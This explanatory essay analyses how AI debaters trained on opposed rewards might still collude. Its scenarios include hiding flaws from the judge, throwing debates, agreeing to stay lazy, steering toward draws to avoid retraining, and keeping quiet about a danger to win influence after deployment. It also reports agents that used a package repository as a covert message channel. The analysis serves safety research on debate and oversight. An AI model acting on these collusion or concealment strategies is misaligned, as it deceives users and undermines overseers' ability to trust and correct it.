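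Changing how the winner is chosen can reduce what a pair gains by colluding, but can't eliminate it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Some pair must have a combined chance of first place of at most 2/3. One member of that pair can throw their game and leave the other unbeaten, and a fair tournament must choose an unbeaten player as the winner. Throwing the game therefore raises the pair's combined chance by at least 1/3. Schneider and colleagues prove that a randomly drawn knockout never lets a pair gain more than 1/3. Rules that choose the player with the most wins allow much larger gains, because in a large field where everyone has the same number of wins, almost any pair can make one of its members the winner by fixing a single game.

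The thrower's loss matters too, since someone has to persuade it to lose. In the example above, B's gain is twice A's loss. Ding, Li and Wang (2026), in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?*, consider rules that always pick an unbeaten player as the winner and never let a player improve its own chance of winning by losing a game. No such rule can keep the gain below twice the loss in every tournament, but they construct one that never lets it exceed three times the loss. Under either ratio, a purely selfish player in a single tournament won't throw a game, but a player who expects repayment or cares about its partner's success might.

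Learning agents may not find such alliances by themselves. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 simple three-player games with a fixed total payoff. In 54% of them, one player could adopt a fixed strategy that left the other two in a social dilemma, where they would do better by cooperating but had reason not to. The researchers used policy gradients to train agents on two of these games against a player with such a strategy, and the agents failed to ally.

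A longer game gave the same result. Each of three players starts with five chips and, on each turn, either gives one to another player or throws it away. The player who ends with the most chips wins, and players who tie share the prize. If everyone throws their chips away, each gets 1/3. Two players who swap chips can get 1/2 each, but either would do better by accepting a chip and giving none back. Three independent learners soon learned to throw all their chips away.

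Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's moves. The copied learner began giving chips once it learned that the program would return them, and the two shared first place. Alliances also formed when the researchers let agents sign contracts that the game enforced. These agents were small networks that started from random behaviour, and they needed either a partner that already reciprocated or enforced contracts. A language model has already been trained on text about alliances before it is trained to compete, so it may need less help.

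### Stakes the judge doesn't score

Two agents can also share an interest in something outside the score, most simply in saving effort. A language model doesn't get tired, but its trainer may penalize long answers, or it may have learned to prefer short ones. Suppose a debater gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, minus 0.2 if it tries hard. If both debaters try, each wins half the time and averages −0.2. If neither tries, each averages 0. If only one tries, it wins 75% of the time and averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while the other averages −0.5.

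This is a prisoner's dilemma in which trying hard takes the place of defecting. Over repeated debates, grim trigger can keep both of them lazy if

0 ≥ 0.3(1 − δ) − 0.2δ,

which requires a discount factor of at least 0.6. The rewards from the judge still add up to zero in every debate. The shared gain is the 0.2 that each saves by not trying, and the user pays for it with a worse debate.

Some agents might also want to avoid being changed by training. In the earlier policy-gradient example, a win or a loss changed the debater's habits, but a reward of 0 would have left them unchanged. Two agents that cared more about keeping their habits than about winning would therefore both prefer a draw. In the DeepMind experiment, where eight votes decided the rewards, they might aim for a four-to-four split. Neither would want to break the deal, since a win would change its habits as much as a loss.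 Carrying out the deal would be harder, because the agents would have to predict the judge accurately and understand how the trainer turned votes into updates.

Influence after deployment is a more serious stake. In the debate about two pension plans, suppose both plans would let an AI system manage the user's savings, and Alice and Bob both want this. Either could win by explaining the danger, but the user would then reject both plans. If the influence is worth v to each debater and neither mentions the danger, each averages v. If one mentions it, that debater gets 1 for winning, the other gets −1, and neither gets v. If both mention it, each averages 0.

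When v is greater than 1, each debater keeps quiet even if they will never meet again. It doesn't need to trust its opponent or expect a favour, because it would lose more by exposing the danger than it would gain by winning. When v is 0.6, a debater would expose the danger in a single debate, but two debaters who expected many similar debates could stay silent with a discount factor of only 0.4, and a larger outside stake would lower the discount factor they need.

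Isolating the judge can remove some of these stakes. Cohen's essay *The “AI Debate” Debate* proposes putting the human moderator in a sealed room and ending the debate when they leave. Debaters who care only about the verdict then have no reason to trick the moderator into running harmful code outside, because the debate will be over before the code runs. But debaters who care about what happens after the verdict can still work together to influence what the moderator does after leaving the room.

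### Different goals and different beliefs

Opposed rewards don't guarantee that two agents will learn opposed goals. A commenter on Kovařík's essay illustrates this with a judge who rewards an agent by pressing a button. During training, every press involves a human finger near the button, the button moving, and a current in a wire. The agent might come to want any of these instead of the reward, and no one could tell which from its training.

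Suppose Alice comes to want a finger on her button, and Bob to want no current in her wire. As long as the button works normally, exactly one of them gets what they want. If someone cuts the wire and the judge then presses the button, both get what they want.

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The judge presses the working button | 1 | 0 |
| The judge doesn't press it | 0 | 1 |
| Someone cuts the wire, and the judge presses the button | 1 | 1 |

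Only the first two outcomes occurred in training, so the two goals looked perfectly opposed. Once the wire is cut, neither agent has a reason to repair it. The commenter adds that debate could still work if both agents learned the same substitute for reward. For instance, if each wanted a finger on its own button, cutting wires wouldn't end their conflict.

Kovařík replies that an AI that might tamper with its surroundings is dangerous even without an opponent, so trainers should address that problem separately rather than rely on a second agent to stop it. This is a good reason not to worry too much about the wire. But the goals that AIs learn in place of reward could also be compatible in an ordinary debate. Suppose Alice learns to want the judge to accept her answer, and Bob, her critic, learns to want to list as many faults as possible, because long lists usually persuaded the judge to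 reject her answer in training. Both can get what they want if Bob lists dozens of trivial faults and leaves out the fatal one. Neither has to make a sacrifice or tamper with anything, though no experiment described here has shown two debaters doing this.

Even agents with exactly opposed goals can cooperate if they disagree about the facts. In the commenter's example, one AI believes a physical constant is 123 and the other believes it is 124. They could build a third AI that finds out the value and presses the button only if it is 123. Both would expect to benefit. In Kovařík's example, you hate someone and believe a piece of chocolate is poisoned, while they believe it is harmless, so you are both happy for them to eat it.

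The arithmetic is the same as for a bet. Suppose Alice thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and Bob thinks it is 30% likely. They bet one point, which Alice wins from Bob if the claim is true and Bob wins from Alice if it is false. Alice expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, and Bob expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Both expect to gain even though their actual payoffs will sum to zero.

Two things limit such deals. The loser would rather not pay once the facts come out, so the agents need a way to settle the bet automatically, which the third AI provides. The agents must also still disagree after each learns what the other believes. If they disagree only because they have seen different evidence, Bob's eagerness to bet should make Alice wonder what he knows.

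Kovařík had assumed that the debaters were copies of each other, which he thought would remove most of these problems. Two copies start with the same knowledge and presumably the same learned goals. They could still diverge during the debate, but he didn't see how, though he admitted that this wasn't a strong argument. His reply is more convincing when both copies have the same task than when one solves problems and the other criticises the solutions, because a model trained in both roles might learn different goals in each.

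*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) provides some evidence on whether copies agree during a debate. Ten language models each debated a copy of themselves on six policy questions. Each debater's prompt described its opponent as equally capable. After each of its three speeches, a debater privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, although the two copies' chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. In 35% of these debates, both copies' final estimates were above 75%.

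Reminding the debaters that their chance of winning was exactly 50% made a large difference in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment. The average estimate started at 50% and rose only to 57.1%, and no debate ended with both copies above 75%. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the chances they stated may not match how they would have acted. Still, copies that start alike can evidently come to disagree, at least about which of them is winning.

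This disagreement wouldn't necessarily help them collude. If both copies think they have a 75% chance of winning, each expects an average of 0.5 from fighting on, so a truce that gives each of them 0 looks like a bad deal to both. They might agree to double the stakes, but this would give them more reason to attack each other's arguments. A disagreement about the question itself, such as which pension plan will perform better, would leave more room for the bets that Kovařík's commenter had in mind, but the experiment didn't measure that kind of disagreement.

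### One model in both seats

In the self-play that Irving and colleagues favour, one model plays both sides, so it matters whose reward the model tries to maximise. If each copy tries to maximise only its own reward, the copies are opponents. If each tries to maximise the total reward of all copies, it has no reason to prefer that either side win, because the two sides' rewards always add up to the same total.

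A model of this second kind is like a company that sponsors both teams in a final. The company gets the trophy whoever wins, so it can choose the result for other reasons. Likewise, any other preference the model has, however slight, will decide how both copies argue. If it prefers short debates, both copies can stop early. If it wants the user to visit Bali, Alice can choose not to mention Bob's mistake about the passport. The copies don't need threats to keep to this arrangement, because a copy that broke it to win would add nothing to the total.

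Copies that each want their own side to win might still coordinate because they reason alike. In a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if each copy is sure that the other will make the same choice, it expects either 3 each for cooperating or 1 each for defecting, so cooperation looks better. Decision theorists dispute whether an agent should use this reasoning when its choice can't cause the other's, but a model that reasoned this way could cooperate even without future rounds.

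The same reasoning doesn't help copies in a debate where only winning counts. If they take each seat equally often, their average score is 0 whether their shared rule is to mention every flaw they find or to keep quiet.

The same conclusion holds for players who coordinate through a shared signal. A *correlated equilibrium* is a plan in which a signal recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. In matching pennies, suppose the signal recommends heads to both players half the time and tails to both the other half. Their coins always match, so Even always wins, and Odd would gain by disobeying. *Correlated optimin* (2026) proves that every correlated equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game gives each player exactly the value of the game. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020) gives the intuition that at least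 one player can always play independently without losing anything.

When both rules average 0, winning gives the copies no reason to prefer honesty to silence. In the example where trying hard lowers a debater's reward by 0.2, ordinary opponents needed repeated debates and a discount factor of at least 0.6 to keep from trying hard, because each was tempted to try while the other didn't. Copies that expect to make the same choice don't have that temptation. Each gets −0.2 if both try and 0 if neither does, so both stop trying in the first debate.

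This works best when the copies face the same decision. Once Alice has found a fatal flaw and Bob has found nothing, she can infer little about what he will do from her own decision to speak, and speaking wins her the debate. She would stay quiet only if the model stuck to a rule of silence that it would have chosen before knowing which copy would find a flaw.

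## Episode boundaries and how far ahead training looks

Many of the deals described so far require a debater to give something up in one debate for the sake of a later one. Training can directly reward this only if the later consequences of an action affect the updates to the model's weights. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith warns that calling something an episode doesn't prevent later consequences from affecting those updates. A trainer who calls each debate an episode may therefore be wrong to assume that nothing after the verdict affects them.

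### Two meanings of an episode

An *intuitive episode* is a unit designers choose to call an episode because it seems natural, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with a user. An *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If a model trains from January through June, its incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens after training stops can affect an update. It could be far shorter, depending on how the model is trained.

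The two often coincide, since designers tend to choose a unit that ends when the environment resets and the model's actions stop having any obvious effect. But a badly chosen unit can mislead them. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A transformer, the standard design for language models, reuses its computation at one token when it predicts the tokens that follow, so training also shapes that computation to help with later predictions. Someone who called each prediction an episode might miss this and wrongly conclude that training never pushes a model to prepare for anything later.

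In reinforcement learning for language models, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an episode ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of its response. A debater gives several responses before the verdict, so a trainer has to decide whether the early ones share in the reward. The usual rule, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets out, gives an action at step t credit for

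Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

up to the last step of the episode, where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. Usually the only reward comes at the end, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that trainers often set γ to 1. If the whole debate is one episode, every statement in it then gets full credit for the verdict. Rewards from the next debate don't appear in the sum.

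### One point today or ten tomorrow

Carlsmith tests whether training reinforces whatever leads a model to give up some reward now for more in a later episode. His example is an agent that makes one choice a day, where the designers call each day an episode. The agent can take 1 point for itself, or take nothing and leave 10 points for the next day's agent.

An agent that always leaves the 10 gets 10 points a day, and one that always takes the 1 gets 1 point a day. Let p be the probability that the agent leaves the 10. Its long-run average reward is

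10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p,

which goes up as p goes up. On any particular day, though, yesterday's choice has already settled whether the agent starts with 10 points or none. If s is that starting amount, the agent's expected reward for the day is

s + (1 − p),

which goes down as p goes up. A policy gradient with one-day episodes follows the second expression, so it teaches the agent to take the 1.

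Suppose the agent currently chooses by tossing a coin. It starts half its days with 10 points and takes the 1 point on half its days, so it averages 5.5 points a day. A common version of the rule strengthens or weakens each action according to how far that day's reward was above or below the average.

| Start of the day | Agent leaves the 10 | Agent takes the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points from yesterday | 10 − 5.5 = +4.5 | 11 − 5.5 = +5.5 |
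| Nothing from yesterday | 0 − 5.5 = −5.5 | 1 − 5.5 = −4.5 |
| Average | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The rule strengthens whichever action the agent chose on a good day and weakens whichever it chose on a bad day. Over many days these effects cancel, leaving a small, steady push towards taking the 1. Good days then become rarer, and the agent's score drifts from 5.5 points a day towards 1. The rule never credits yesterday's choice for today's 10 points, because yesterday's update is already over.

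Carlsmith reaches the same conclusion about ordinary policy gradients but calls his understanding "too-hazy". He based that understanding on conversations with people who know more about reinforcement learning, and one case still confused him. If the agent doesn't know whether it is having a good day, a good day's reward will be much higher than it expected. He asks whether training would then give extra reinforcement, at least initially, to policies that lead to good days.

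This worry is reasonable because, in the table, the luck of the starting point moves each update by about 5 points either way, while the choice makes a difference of only 1. A few lucky days on which the agent left the 10 could push it the wrong way for a while, especially if each update is large. But on average the luck cancels exactly, whatever the value of p, because a good start raises the reward for both actions equally.

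Some methods for training language models remove even the luck. In the leave-one-out method, which *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* calls widely used, the trainer samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. Suppose four answers all start from a good day. Two leave the 10 and get 10 points each, and two take the 1 and get 11 each. Each answer that leaves the 10 is 2/3 of a point below the average of the other three, and each answer that takes the 1 is 2/3 above. On a bad day the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the differences are the same. As long as all the answers share a starting point, what an earlier episode left behind can't affect the update.

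Each of these points depends on the training method, and Carlsmith says he would want to work through the details of a particular training process before ruling out an incentive to optimise across episodes.

### An agent against its past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the first test of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They were worried about systems such as news recommenders, which can become more accurate either by getting better at predicting users' clicks or by making users more predictable. The task and the score both give the system an incentive to change its users, but whether it learns to act on that incentive may depend on the training method. The researchers call an incentive hidden if the method would never teach a system to pursue it, and revealed if the method would.

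Their simplest test for reinforcement learning is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous choice, with these rewards.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 a round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to maximize only its reward in the current round. It passed the test if it learned to defect. The agent consisted of a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting, and it had no access to its action from the previous round.

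With REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient, the agents passed. They almost never learned to cooperate, as the calculation for Carlsmith's example would suggest.

The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of rounds, called the interval, the outer loop ranks the learners by their reward in the last round, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly changes every learner's learning rate. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner still trained with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero between these steps.

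Ranking favours cooperators because it compares whole learners rather than single choices. A learner that cooperates with a steady probability p gets an average of

p − p/2 − 1/2 = p/2 − 1/2

per round. If p is 0.9, this is −0.05, and if p is 0.1, it is −0.45. REINFORCE pushes every learner towards defecting, while the outer loop keeps replacing defectors with copies of cooperators.

The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners for the outer loop to copy, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy them before REINFORCE changes them.

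### Two routes to cooperation

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations for these results. One is that the outer loop optimises over more than one round. If an interval lasts ten rounds, a learner that cooperates early can collect the benefit before the outer loop ranks it. To isolate this effect, they replaced the population with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the agent to increase its total reward over the interval. Agents then learned to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one round.

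This can't explain why population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one round. The other explanation is that an agent's present behaviour is correlated with its past behaviour. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it is probably benefiting from that earlier cooperation. An outer loop that copies successful learners will therefore tend to copy cooperators.

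Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one of them, A₁, switches to defecting. After every round, the outer loop replaces the worst agent's policy with a copy of the best agent's. They describe the first two rounds, and the rest of this table follows from the same rules.

| Round | A₁ | A₂ | Other three | Copying after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A₁'s policy over A₂'s |
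| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A₂'s policy over A₁'s, with no effect |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator's policy over A₁'s |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator's policy over A₁'s, with no effect |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator's policy over A₂'s |

Each defector does well for one round, while it still benefits from its earlier cooperation. After that, its defection hurts it, and by the end of round 5 all five agents are cooperators again, even though no single comparison covers more than one round.

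The researchers also looked for the correlation effect without an outer loop, using Q-learning. A Q-learning agent estimates each action's reward and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Here the estimate was the action's average reward so far, and the agent explored by choosing at random 10% of the time.

If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would learn to defect. But an agent that picks the action with the higher estimated reward tends to repeat its last action. It mostly cooperates after cooperating, which gets 0, and defects after defecting, which gets −1/2. The two estimates can then stay close together. Whenever the estimate for defecting is higher, the agent switches to defecting, gets 1/2 once, and then gets −1/2 in every round until that estimate falls below the one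 for cooperating and it switches back.

In a set of 30 runs by Krueger and colleagues, only 10 Q-learning agents learned to cooperate most of the time. The five runs they highlight make cooperation look more common, because in three of them the agent cooperated in about 80–90% of rounds. The researchers also encouraged cooperation by giving each agent an artificial memory of getting −1/2 for defecting and starting it as though it had just cooperated. Without this set-up, every agent learned to defect, but with it cooperation lasted in runs as long as 50,000 rounds.

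*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect this kind of cooperation to be fragile. It covers problems in which the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. The classic example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, open box alone. In the paper's version, an agent that takes only the closed box gets 10 if the predictor filled it and 0 if not. An agent that takes both boxes gets 15 if the closed box was filled and 5 if not. Taking both therefore gets 5 more whatever the predictor has done, but an agent that reliably takes only the closed box gets 10, while one that reliably takes both gets 5.

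Bell and colleagues study learners that, like Q-learners, estimate the value of each action. They prove that if the estimates become accurate and the learner eventually chooses only the action it rates highest, it can settle only on a policy whose actions are all optimal given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking both boxes. In the dilemma against a past self, it would mean defecting, which always earns 1/2 more reward once the previous choice is fixed. The theorem doesn't rule out the cooperation that Krueger and colleagues saw, because their agents kept choosing at random 10% of the time. Bell and colleagues also show that some learners never settle on any policy, so a mixture of cooperation and defection could persist without violating the theorem.

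### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. They ran as many copies of the environment as there were learners and moved every learner to a different copy after each round. When a learner cooperated, the benefit went to whichever learner arrived next, which was a rival in the ranking, so cooperators no longer had an advantage in the outer loop.

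Context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one round, where agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no agent cooperated more than half the time. Context swapping also worked in a companion prediction test, in which a learner could deliberately guess one number badly to make another easier to predict later.

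Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article, where a small network predicted which article a reader would click. Showing an article made that type of reader more interested in the topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. Population-based training made the network more accurate, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it changed readers more when networks were over 60% accurate and less when they were below 60%, so only fairly capable networks seem to have responded to the incentive to change readers. Context swapping did little to slow these changes. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the news service become different from one another, so what works in one copy may not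 work in the next.

In a population of debaters, the equivalent would be to change opponents after every debate. If Alice does Bob a favour and then faces Carol, Bob can't return it. This might help prevent deals between particular pairs, but it would do little in self-play, where every opponent has the same weights.

A larger difference between these experiments and debate is how cooperation affects an agent's total reward. The agent in the dilemma raises its own total by cooperating with its later self, so the outer loop can select for that cooperation. Taking turns losing doesn't raise Alice's or Bob's total, so an outer loop that copies the agents with the highest totals wouldn't favor it. A rule that keeps every agent with at least one win could favor turn-taking.

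No one appears to have published a test of whether two agents trained on opposed rewards learn to cooperate across episodes. There also seem to be no replications of the tests by Krueger and colleagues, or versions of them for language models. The direct evidence therefore comes from one 2020 paper on very small agents. It is good evidence that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't show how often large models would learn to take later episodes into account, or whether opponents that did so would help each other.

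### What can cross the boundary

Even if each debate starts afresh, several things can link it to later ones. Some pass on information, which lets an agent act on what happened in earlier debates. Others apply selection across debates, which can reward an agent for its effects on later ones.

The model's weights are the most obvious way for one debate to influence the next, because every update changes them and the next debate starts from the updated weights. When one model plays both sides, anything it learns in one role can affect the other. This also applies to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), where a single language model plays both attacker and defender. Weights can carry a general habit, such as leaving a certain kind of flaw unmentioned. They are much less suited to recording that Bob owes Alice a favour from a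 particular debate, since training on thousands of debates changes the same weights.

Stored memory can keep that kind of record. In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents checked each other's work over ten episodes, with each agent carrying notes forward. Before any special training, no pair started out approving work without the required evidence, but both agents did so in 65% of episodes overall. The agents shared rewards, so they had no conflict of interest to overcome.

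Agents can also exchange information through unintended channels. Luo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI used a package repository as a shared message board.

Memory and messages make a deal across episodes easier to carry out, but whether training rewards an agent for making one depends on what the update compares. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, deliberately used updates that covered several episodes. Their language model played the same game three times, starting over each time but with a full transcript of the earlier attempts. Its reward was the number of attempts that succeeded.

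Suppose the model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt when it plays for an immediate win. It then averages 1.5 successes in three attempts. If it uses the first attempt to explore, fails, and succeeds in the other two, it gets 2. The training update compares this total with those from other sets of three attempts and reinforces everything the model did, including the failed exploration. After training on games such as Minesweeper and Wordle, the model also improved over successive attempts at two games it had never practised, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind.

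If a designer calls each attempt an episode, the intuitive episode is one game, but the incentivized episode is three. Lin and colleagues wanted this, and they stopped at three mainly because longer histories wouldn't fit in the model's context window. Their model had to learn about a game rather than bargain with an opponent, but grouping several debates under one reward would create a similar incentive to accept an early loss if it led to a larger gain later in the group.

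An outer loop around training can create an incentive to look beyond the current episode, even if the individual updates don't change. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Mark Xu, 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, learning as they go, and the trainer keeps the one that does best in the last game. If agents can sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one, this procedure puts at least some pressure on them to do so.

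Researchers also create an outer loop when they try several training runs and keep the best. Carlsmith thinks this selection is usually weak enough to ignore beside gradient descent, which makes the ordinary updates. Choosing one of 1,000 agents conveys at most about ten bits of information, and choosing the best of eight runs conveys three, while gradient descent may adjust a model thousands of times. The results with short intervals also suggest that frequent selection matters more than a single choice at the end. Still, weak selection could matter if the updates favored neither option, for instance when two debaters averaged the same reward.

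### Goals without a time limit

If a trainer checks all of this and finds that nothing beyond the verdict can affect the updates, then training doesn't directly reward a debater for looking further ahead. The debater might still look further ahead, because training selects goals only through the behaviour they produce.

Carlsmith imagines a model that trains in ten-minute episodes to collect gold coins. It might learn to want coins within the ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible over all time. If nothing it does in one episode affects the coins available in another, both goals lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. Similarly, a debater that wants to win this debate and one that wants to win as many debates as possible will argue the same way until they have a chance to lose one debate in order to win others.

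Carlsmith's main reason to expect longer-term goals is that goals don't normally come with a time limit. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may have the goal of getting it solved, and may keep that goal after the five minutes are up. The model would have to learn a time limit in addition to the goal itself. A model may also have no clear sense of calendar time during training. If it measures time in tokens or simulated steps, even a time-limited goal could cover a much longer period once the model is working in the real world.

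Carlsmith offers human evolution as an analogy. Natural selection has had only a few billion years, so it can't have favoured anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people care about such effects. They often come to care by reflecting on a mix of more immediate desires. He doesn't put much weight on the comparison, because many people never reflect in this way and many who do still choose short-term goals.

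There are also reasons to expect training to remove long-range goals. It penalises them whenever they reduce the model's reward within the episode. If the model with five minutes for a mathematics problem spends them writing a letter urging future generations to solve it, it will get a low score. Even a model that doesn't give up reward in this way may waste effort on consequences that can't affect its reward. Trainers can test for long-range goals by offering a model fewer coins now in return for more later, then train it not to accept.

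This test works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it does, a model that wants coins over all time might turn down the offer, because accepting would lead the trainers to change its goal. A debater that passed a similar test could be indifferent to later debates or could have recognised the test. Training may also fail to remove a long-range goal that lowers the model's reward only slightly.

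Carlsmith also considers whether gradient descent could create a long-range goal because such a goal gives the model a reason to score well in training. He is less sure about this. Gradient descent changes a model through small steps, each of which has to improve the reward, and slightly lengthening a goal's horizon might not improve it. He compares it to adjusting the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family until he cares about the distant future instead. No tiny adjustment seems likely to do it. But he notes that similar intuitions about the evolution of eyes turned out to be wrong.

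Developers sometimes want a model to care about what happens after an episode. In Carlsmith's example, they train a chatbot to be harmless through short conversations, but they want it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. A supervisor can also reward an action today because she predicts it will raise a company's profits next year. The update depends on her prediction rather than on the profits, so the incentivized episode is still short, but a model that really aims at next year's profits might score best.

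A model can also produce far-sighted plans without caring about the future. Someone who can recognise good steps towards making a billion dollars legally, but can't come up with them, might reward a model for each good step it suggests. The model could do very well while wanting only the next reward. So a debater's careful forecast of a pension plan's value in thirty years is weak evidence that the debater cares what happens then.

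These are arguments rather than experimental results, and they leave open how often short-episode training produces long-range goals. The consequences for debate also depend on what the goal is. Two debaters that want only to win have no reason to cooperate, however far ahead they look. But if both want an AI system to manage the user's savings, they could both keep quiet about the exit fee, even if no training update ever depended on anything after the verdict.

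## Contests lost on purpose

A *thrown contest* is one that a side loses on purpose for the sake of something outside it. In the bargain over the vacation and pension plans, Alice threw the first debate by keeping quiet about a flaw. If she had missed the flaw, or mentioned it and failed to convince the judge, she would have lost honestly. The transcript can be the same whether she misses the flaw or hides it, so a trainer can't always tell which happened.

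A player can throw a contest without the opponent's involvement, as a boxer does when he takes a gambler's money to lose and the other boxer knows nothing about it. An agreed draw is different because neither side loses, although players may agree to one for similar reasons. A model that deliberately fails a test to hide its abilities also underperforms, but no opponent benefits. The debater in Kovařík's example who keeps quiet to avoid a penalty for confusing the judge isn't throwing the debate, because silence gets it a higher reward in that same debate.

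Two opponents will trade thrown contests only if both end up better off. Each must also recognise the other as a partner, since a stranger would take the free win and give nothing back. They need a way to detect a broken promise, and the first winner must repay the loser, in a later contest or some other way. Human competitors have sometimes met all these conditions, even in sports where every match has one winner and one loser.

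### The eighth win

In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt (2002) looked for thrown matches among Japan's elite sumo wrestlers. In each of six tournaments a year, 66 wrestlers fight 15 bouts each, one a day. A wrestler with eight or more wins rises in the rankings, and one with seven or fewer falls. Most wins are worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about eleven. Duggan and Levitt estimate that a place is worth roughly $3,000 a year on average. The eighth win is therefore a threshold much like the one in the earlier example, where agents had to win at least one debate to be kept.

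Suppose a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets an equally good opponent with eight wins and six losses on the last day. A win is worth eleven places to the first wrestler and three to the second, so if they fight honestly, they can expect to gain 5.5 and 1.5 places, or seven in total. If the second throws the bout, the first gains eleven places and the second gains none. Together they are four places better off, which is worth about $12,000 a year.

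The data cover almost every top-rank bout between January 1989 and January 2000, more than 32,000 in all. If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% and 26.0%. Wrestlers who needed a win on the last day to reach eight won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. For wrestlers within reach of an eighth win, the excess was about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12, with no clear excess on day 11. When one of two equal wrestlers throws a bout, the other's chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%. If thrown bouts explain the whole excess on the last day, then about half of the last-day bouts in which a wrestler needed a win to reach eight were thrown.

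An innocent explanation is that a wrestler with more to gain tries harder. To test this, Duggan and Levitt looked at later matches between the same two wrestlers. The table gives the win rate of the wrestler who had needed the eighth win, in percentage points above or below the baseline.

| Meeting | If he won the bout he needed | If he lost it |
|---|---|---|
| One or two meetings before | +2.0 | −4.1 |
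| First meeting after | −8.2 | −5.6 |
| Second meeting after | +3.1 | −6.1 |

The wrestlers who won did unusually badly the next time they faced the same opponent and then recovered, while those who lost showed no such dip. A returned favour explains this pattern well, but extra effort in the first bout can't easily account for it.

Other results count against effort as the main explanation. The excess disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was covering allegations of match-rigging, and in bouts where the opponent was in the running for a prize and so had more to lose. Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the eighth win did 26 points better than usual. There was no significant excess when either wrestler had been named as clean, though clean wrestlers presumably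 want an eighth win as much as anyone.

It is less clear how the wrestlers enforced their deals. They couldn't sign a binding contract, but 74% of pairs who met when one of them was close to an eighth win met again within a year. About two-thirds of the extra wins went back to the opponent at the next meeting, which isn't enough to make up for a thrown bout. In the example above, the opponent gave up 1.5 places on average. Winning an ordinary bout for certain instead of half the time would give him 1.5 back, so even a guaranteed win in return would only leave him where he started. Duggan and Levitt also conclude that there must have been some other payment, though they had no evidence for the rumours that it was cash.

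Some of the repayment may have gone through the wrestlers' *stables*, the groups in which they live and train. When wrestlers close to an eighth win had done 10 percentage points better than usual in other bouts between two stables, a wrestler from either stable in the same position was about 3 points more likely to win. A win is worth far more to a wrestler who needs his eighth, so both stables could gain by trading favours.

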